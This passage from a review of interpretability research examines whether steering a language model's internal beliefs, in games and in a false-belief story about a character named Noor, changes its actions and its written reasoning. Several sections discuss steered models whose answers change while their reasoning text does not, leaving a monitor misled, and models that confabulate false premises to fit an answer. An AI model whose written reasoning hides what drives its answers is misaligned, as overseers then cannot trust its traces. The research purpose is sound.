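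The measure is total variation distance, which for two actions is the difference in the probability of choosing A. Suppose the model plays A 40% of the time without steering and would play it 70% of the time if the belief were true. If steering raises the 40% to 45%, the distance falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the trial counts as a success. The success rate, which would be 50% by chance, therefore measures how often steering moves play in the right direction, but not how far.

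In the A-or-B games, steering moved play towards the target in around 70% of trials. In poker, the success rate of steering gpt-oss 20B was close to chance. Steering was also at chance in Chameleon, probably because it used the same untrained word vectors that had decoded the secret word poorly. The Chameleon result is therefore little evidence about whether the model uses its estimate of the word.

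In poker, an opponent bets differently with a high card than with a low one, so the model could react to the bets without estimating the card. Steering the card estimate alone would not reproduce that reaction, even if the model used the estimate whenever it had one.

### Payoffs the models leave unclaimed

Sobotka and colleagues also measured what the decoded beliefs would be worth to a player who used them well. If b is the decoded belief about the opponent's next move and u(a, a′) is the player's payoff when it plays a and the opponent plays a′, the best response is the action a that maximises

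Σ b(a′) u(a, a′), summed over the opponent's actions a′.

Applying this rule to the decoded beliefs would have beaten the models' own play in about 95% of the A-or-B games. Sobotka and colleagues base what they call the belief-action gap on this result.

The percentage is a poor guide to the size of the loss, because a best response beats any player who sometimes picks the worse action, even one who picks the better action 99% of the time. The paper also reports a more informative score, which is 0 for random play and 100 for the best response to the opponent's true strategy. Llama 3.1 70B's own play scored 34, while best responses to its decoded beliefs would have scored about 97. With two actions, a score of 34 is equivalent to choosing the better one about 67% of the time, with each game weighted by how much is at stake.

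Some of this loss does not involve beliefs about the opponent. In the game that Sobotka and colleagues show, playing B earns 9.6 points instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B, so B is better whatever the model believes. The researchers drew the payoffs uniformly between 0 and 10, so if the draws were independent, about half of the games have an action that is always better. Playing the other action in those games is a failure to compare payoffs. Even if best responses improved on the model's play in every one of those games, they would still have to improve on it in about 90% of the rest, where the belief does matter, to reach the overall 95%.

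The models' bias toward the letter A probably accounts for some of the loss. When A was the best response, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, its probabilities were much lower and varied widely. The bias followed the letter A when the researchers relabelled the actions, so it was not a bias toward the first option listed. A model that chose correctly 90% of the time when A was better and 45% of the time when B was better would average 67.5%, close to the equivalent figure for Llama.

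A player could achieve much of the same gain by counting the opponent's past moves, which predict its strategy almost as well as the probe does. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models would have done better by acting on the beliefs they stated. Because the gap does not depend on decoding a hidden belief, it is more convincing as evidence about how the models play, but less convincing as evidence that they ignore a privately held belief.

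Another of their results suggests that good play may not require the belief they probed for. In the experiment with two types of opponent, the larger models chose the best response most often in the three-step condition, where probes decoded the opponent's type least well. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have chosen their moves directly from the payoffs and past moves, without working out the opponent's type.

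### Beliefs written into the prompt

A model that has trouble using a belief in its activations might do better if the belief is written out. Sobotka and colleagues decoded each model's belief, added it to the prompt as text and had the model choose again. The models' choices often changed considerably, and the researchers conclude that models respond more strongly to written beliefs than to internal ones.

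The comparison between steering and prompting is indirect because the two effects were measured differently. The steering measure was how often play moved towards a target, while the prompting measure was how much choices differed, in any direction, from those made without the written belief. Any added sentence might change the choices somewhat, so adding an irrelevant or deliberately wrong belief would show how much of the prompting effect depends on the content.

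The written beliefs somewhat reduced the model's preference for A and made it more likely to choose B when B was the best response, but they did not consistently raise payoffs. Even with a good estimate of its opponent's strategy and a full payoff table, a model still has to calculate which action has the higher payoff, and the lack of consistent improvement suggests that this calculation is a large part of the problem. More capable models may handle it better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and play mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

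### Explanations for weak steering

Sobotka and colleagues offer two explanations for the limited effect of steering. The models may have an accurate belief that matters for their choice but be poor at turning it into an action. Alternatively, the choice may depend on a richer representation spread across many directions, and the probe's direction is only one of them. In that case, the accurate information would be present, but only some of it would reach the decision. The researchers consider the two explanations compatible, since this partial use of the information could be why the models are poor at turning beliefs into actions.

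The prompting results are evidence that the belief's failure to reach the decision is not the whole problem. If it were, writing the belief into the prompt should have improved play more reliably. However, prompt text passes through the same layers, so that information could also fail to reach the decision.

The weak effects could also come from the choice of direction. Sobotka and colleagues steered with probe weights, as Zhu and colleagues did, while the largest improvements on stories like Noor's came from average differences. To test this in poker, researchers could build an average-difference vector from pairs of hands with identical betting, where the opponent's stated card is high in one and low in the other. If adding that vector changed the model's bets as much as the stated cards did, the model could act on an internal estimate of the card, and the original probe would have supplied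 a poor direction for changing that estimate.

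## Whether changing activations changes the written reasoning

The steering results so far concern what a model answered or how it played. To test whether steering also changes the written reasoning, a researcher could give a model Noor's false-belief story, steer it towards "Noor saw the swap", and let it write out its reasoning before it answers. The steering vector could be the average difference in activations between stories where the character sees the event and matched stories where the character misses it. Without steering, a capable model should write that Noor missed the swap and answer that she thinks the pitcher contains oat milk. With steering, the researcher would look for three outcomes.

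| Outcome | What the model writes | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text and answer both change | Noor saw the swap, so she knows it is almond milk | Almond |
| Only the answer changes | Noor did not see the swap, so she still thinks it is oat milk | Almond |
| The text undoes the edit | Noor did not see the swap, so she still thinks it is oat milk | Oat |

If the edit changes both the written reasoning and the answer, a reader of the trace could tell that the model now treats Noor as having seen the swap. The changed text might have caused the new answer, or the edit might have changed each separately. To find out, the researcher could put the original sentence back into the trace and see whether the answer returns to "oat".

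If changing the activations changes only the answer, the written reasoning no longer explains that answer. A monitor reading the reasoning would expect "oat", but the model would answer "almond".

The written reasoning could easily undo the edit, because the model can copy the story's statement that Noor does not see the swap and reason from it. But the model would also answer "oat" if the edit were too weak to have any effect, so the researcher should have the steered model answer without writing any reasoning as well. If it answers "almond" immediately but "oat" after reasoning, the reasoning has reversed the edit's effect.

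Steering should also stop when the story ends, because if it continues while the model writes, it can directly affect the words of the trace and the answer. After it stops, the edited activations can still affect later tokens through attention.

No published study appears to have steered a model's estimate of a character's belief and then scored its written reasoning. The main steering studies on false-belief tasks scored only the models' answers. Letting a steered model write could add a complication, because models may recognise when someone is steering them, according to recent evidence cited by Kouwenhoven and colleagues. It is unclear how that recognition affects what the models do next.

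### Emotional processing in Gemma-3-4B

Chulo and Joshi asked what else changes inside a model when steering improves its score on false-belief questions. They built contrastive vectors from 752 BigToM examples. Steering raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on 1,000 false-belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. They conclude that successful theory of mind in language models comes from emotional understanding rather than analytical reasoning.

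The improvement is hard to interpret. The steered model still scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, since each question had two options in random order. Steering turned 217 wrong answers into right ones, so it must also have turned about 75 right answers into wrong ones. As with Mistral-7B, some of the gain could come from a general bias towards attributing false beliefs, and the evaluation included no true-belief stories that would reveal this bias.

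The claim about emotion rests on the 45 probes for cognitive actions. For each action, Chulo and Joshi had Gemma-3-4B write 700 short first-person stories, for example about someone identifying an emotion or questioning an assumption. They trained each probe to distinguish stories about its action from the others. They counted how many layers, from 10 to 20, a probe detected its action in, with and without steering. With steering, the count rose by 1.73 layers for perceiving emotions and 1.63 for generating hypotheses, and fell by 1.24 for questioning.

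The paper's summary gives a rise of 2.23 for perceiving emotions and a fall of 0.78 for questioning. The two sets of figures may come from different points in the prompt, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The same discrepancy appears in the version that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) published in *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers. The changes are small when averaged over whole categories. Emotional actions rose by 0.20 to 0.35 of a layer out of 11, while analytical actions changed by −0.19 to +0.06.

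Probes trained on these synthetic stories are a weak basis for the claim, because they may have learned the vocabulary and tone that Gemma uses when asked to write about emotions. BigToM's stories are third-person accounts of things like milk and mangoes, and Chulo and Joshi do not describe checking that the emotion probes respond to emotion in those stories.

Steering can also move a probe's reading without changing how the model processes the story. At a layer where the researcher adds the vector αv, a linear probe with weights w gives

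w · (h + αv) + b = (w · h + b) + α(w · v).

The last term is the same for every story, so if the emotion probe's weights happen to point partly along the steering vector, the probe's score rises whatever the story is about. Later layers complicate this, but steering with other vectors of the same length as a control would show how much of the shift is specific to theory of mind.

Even if emotional processing did increase, it might not have caused the better answers. To justify the word "mediated", Chulo and Joshi would have to remove the emotion direction while steering and show that the gain disappears. They also suggest that the result challenges the idea that models' social reasoning relies on a deliberate chain of thought. But Gemma wrote no reasoning in this experiment, because the researchers only compared the probabilities of the letters "a" and "b".

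### Reasoning written for a steered answer

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) comes closest to the three-outcome test. The researchers steered the model's own belief about the answer, rather than a belief it attributed to someone else, in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models answered two-option questions about anachronisms, logic, social norms and sports. The researchers recorded activations just before the reasoning began, when the eventual answer could usually already be decoded. They used the average difference in activations between "yes" and "no" cases as the steering vector.

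They took questions a model had answered correctly and pushed the model towards the other answer while it wrote. For every model and task, this changed more answers than pushing equally hard in a random direction at right angles to the vector. GPT-5-mini then checked whether each trace that ended in the wrong answer contained a false premise, and whether the answer followed from the premises.

| | Answer follows | Answer does not follow |
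|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| **At least one false** | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In one case of confabulation, the model was asked whether it is plausible that the footballer Lionel Messi shot a free throw. It correctly answered no without steering. When steered towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that it was plausible. In cases of non-entailment, the model wrote true premises and then gave an answer that they did not support. Hallucination became more common as the steering got stronger, which suggests that strong steering damages the model's reasoning in general.

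Confabulation corresponds to a change in both the text and the answer, and non-entailment to a change in the answer alone. The researchers classified only traces in which the answer had flipped, so they did not report how often the text undoes the edit.

The Messi example makes it harder to interpret a change in both the written reasoning and the answer about Noor. Cox and colleagues steered the model towards an answer, and it also wrote a false premise to match. A vector that favoured "almond" might likewise lead a model to write that Noor saw the swap, even if its estimate of what she saw had not changed first. Asking whether Noor is right about the pitcher's contents would help, because steering towards "Noor saw the swap" should change that answer from "no" to "yes", while steering towards the word "almond" should not.

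Cox and colleagues argue from the non-entailment cases that the answer can change without the written reasoning causing the change. But they steered at every token the model wrote, including the final answer, so, as they acknowledge, the vector could have acted on the answer alone. They also shuffled which option was (A) and which was (B), so the vector cannot have worked by favouring one letter, but it could still have favoured whichever option contained the word "plausible". Stopping the steering just before the answer would be a cleaner test.

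Steering rarely changed the answers of the one reasoning model tested, whichever direction was used, so the results provide little evidence about how steering would affect its written reasoning.

### Editing one written state

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) made a much more precise edit in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They changed a model's internal representation of one item in its trace, left the visible text unchanged, and checked whether the model continued from the text or from the edited value.

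They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle in which a sequence of moves changes a state. The model writes the state after every move. Each state has a visible part with four possible values, which depends only on which moves have been made, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The model writes the bit as P or R. The puzzle's structure implies that

next bit = current bit + c(move, visible part), modulo 2,

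where c is 0 or 1. Each move therefore either keeps the bit or flips it, and the visible part determines which.

Suppose the model has just written P, and the researchers edit the activation at that token to resemble the average activation for R. The prediction now depends on the next move.

| Next move | Continuing from the printed P | Continuing from the edited R |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the bit | P | R |
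| Flips the bit | R | P |

This is a strong test because the known rule distinguishes an edit to the state itself, which should produce R in one row and P in the other, from an edit that merely makes the model more likely to write "R", which would produce R in both. The edit also comes several steps before the final answer, so the model has to keep computing from the new value.

The next bit followed the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in the other. Edits of the same rank in random directions had this effect in about 2% of cases. When the researchers changed the upcoming move, the model's next state usually changed to match.

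They also ruled out simple copying. An activation taken from a real trace might carry information about the next state in that trace, so they inserted such activations before a move that should lead to a different state. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases. The main results also held in Mistral-7B, where the next bit followed the edit in 93% and 94% of cases.

In these tests, the researchers supplied the correct trace up to the edit. They then repeated the experiment with traces that Qwen wrote itself, keeping only those that were correct up to the edited token. In the first version of the puzzle, the next bit followed the edit in 66% of cases, below the 70% threshold they had set for it, and the final answer followed the edit in 72%. In the second version, the figures were 90% for the next bit and 85% for the final answer.

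Here the edit changes both the later text and the answer, but they no longer fit the text already written. Someone who knew the rule could spot the step that does not follow from the printed P. In a minority of cases, the model continued from the printed letter, which in effect cancelled the edit.

The experiment shows that a written token can carry an internal value that later reasoning uses, and that training on traces can produce this effect. It is less clear whether ordinary reasoning traces work this way, because the effect appeared only in models that Shih and colleagues had trained to write every state. The original Qwen model and a version trained only on final answers remained at chance.

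In a similar test for Noor, the customer's order could serve as the equivalent of the next move in the puzzle. If the trace contains "Noor thinks the pitcher holds oat milk", a researcher could edit the activation at "oat" towards "almond". The model should then write that Noor fetches another carton if the customer ordered oat milk, and that she uses the pitcher if the customer ordered almond milk. An edit that only made one of these actions more likely could not produce both results. The prediction is less certain than in the puzzle, because people do not always act on their beliefs in the obvious way.

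### Function vectors and natural activations

Shih and colleagues then asked whether common steering methods also change the state a model computes from. They tested function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over many prompts that demonstrate a task.

In the first version of the puzzle, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the precise edit. Only about 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the small set of directions that the precise edit used, so two edits can lead to similar outputs without making the same change inside the model.

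The researchers looked more closely at two word tasks. A Qwen model converted verbs from present to past tense, and a Llama model translated English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples and then a new word. A scrambled version kept the same example words but paired them wrongly, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The researchers aimed to make the models give the right answer to the scrambled prompt.

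For comparison, the researchers copied the last token's activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later layers. They counted the resulting improvement as 1.

| Change at a single layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |

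"Natural size" is the distance between the activations for the correct and scrambled prompts at that layer. The effective vectors were 77 times the typical natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama.

The copied activation's failure is not very surprising, because the researchers inserted it at an early layer (7 in Qwen and 8 in Llama) and later layers could still read the scrambled examples. Shih and colleagues accept that the model may represent the task elsewhere or build it up later. The sizes of the vectors are more troubling for steering studies, because a change this large may put the model in a state it never reaches by reading text.

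A random direction of equal length may also be too weak a control. In Qwen, a random vector had an effect of only 0.175, but three other vectors with some relation to this task or another had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. All three had a larger effect than the intended vector. In Llama, only the intended vector had much effect.

For Noor, the researcher should therefore compare the length of the steering vector with the natural difference in activations between the twin stories. If the trace changed only when the vector was dozens of times longer than that difference, the researcher would learn little about how the model normally turns its estimate of her belief into words. A vector for some unrelated fact, such as whether the customer paid in cash, would be a better control than a random one.

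### Steering the form of a trace

A trace can also change in ways unrelated to Noor. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered four reasoning behaviours in three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The behaviours were backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing an idea on examples, and bringing in outside knowledge.

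The models wrote reasoning traces for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the passages that showed each behaviour. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each passage began, and subtracted the overall average. They then added or subtracted the resulting vectors while the models worked on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking vector made a model abandon its current approach more often, and subtracting it made the model do so less often. The vectors for uncertainty and example testing worked similarly.

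These vectors control how a trace is written, and the evaluation measured how much of the text showed each behaviour, not whether the model's estimates had changed. If steering towards "Noor saw the swap" made a model write "Wait" more often, the vector might have made the trace more hesitant without changing the model's estimate of her belief. The three-outcome test should therefore score only the trace's statements about what Noor saw and believes, not its length or tone. The vectors' size could be a problem here too, since Venhoff and colleagues scaled each one to the length of the average activation.

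### Errors inserted into the text

The opposite intervention changes the text directly and the activations only indirectly. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took reasoning traces that had led to correct answers, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The error was a changed number, a false claim, or a confident statement of the wrong answer. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often it followed the error.

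| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the harder a task is for a model, the more its answer depends on the written reasoning. Their best evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the question format and the kinds of error stay the same. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

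They also fitted a statistical model in which difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for only 0.8%. These figures understate how much the kind of error matters. On multi-step arithmetic, which they rank as the hardest task, Gemma followed 18.6% of verbal errors but 64.5% of changed numbers. A wrong number corrupts the calculation in progress, whereas a misleading remark may be easy to ignore.

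The rates for BBH are probably too high. Two people labelled a random sample of continuations, and in their agreed labels the rate of error-following was 0% for GSM8K, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BBH, compared with 44% for BBH in the original labels. The order of the tasks stayed the same. The distinction between ignored and corrected errors is much less reliable, because rewording the instructions to the language model that did most of the labelling changed the share of errors labelled as ignored from 4% to 89%.

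The distilled reasoning model followed few of the inserted errors, and Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its own work. For this model, however, the errors were inserted into the explanation that follows the main reasoning. If the model could still read that reasoning, it may have recovered the right answer from it.

Cox and colleagues' results complicate the link with difficulty. When they replaced a whole trace with an ellipsis, most models usually kept the same answer. But when they substituted a misleading trace on the anachronism questions, every model changed its answer more than half the time, although reasoning had helped little on that task. A model can evidently follow text that it does not need to reach its answer. A fully misleading trace also leaves the model less correct reasoning to help it recover than a single altered step does.

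Jia and Mu also tried to control this behaviour by steering activations. Probes could predict whether a model would ignore, correct or follow an error, but steering along a single probe direction did not change how it handled the error. Steering along eight directions at the strongest setting changed 14 of 57 cases in which a model had followed an error.

An inserted error can have a large effect simply because it states an answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave a model 500 reasoning chains with correct steps but a wrong answer in the last line. The model followed the wrong answer in 63% of cases. When the researchers removed that line, it answered correctly 58% of the time, compared with 6% when given only the question. The model could therefore often use the steps, but it tended to follow the stated answer instead.

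Replacing "she thinks it is oat milk" with "she thinks it is almond milk" in a trace about Noor would have the same problem, because the inserted sentence gives the answer. A better edit would change "Noor did not see the swap" to "Noor saw the swap" and leave the model to infer which milk she thinks it is.

A researcher could combine this with steering. While the model reads the false-belief story, the researcher would either leave its activations unchanged or steer them towards "Noor saw the swap", then begin its trace with a statement that she did or did not see it. When the steering and the opening sentence conflict, the answer would show which has more influence. If Jia and Mu are right about difficulty, a model that can easily solve Noor's story should usually reject a false opening sentence, while a weaker model should follow it more often.
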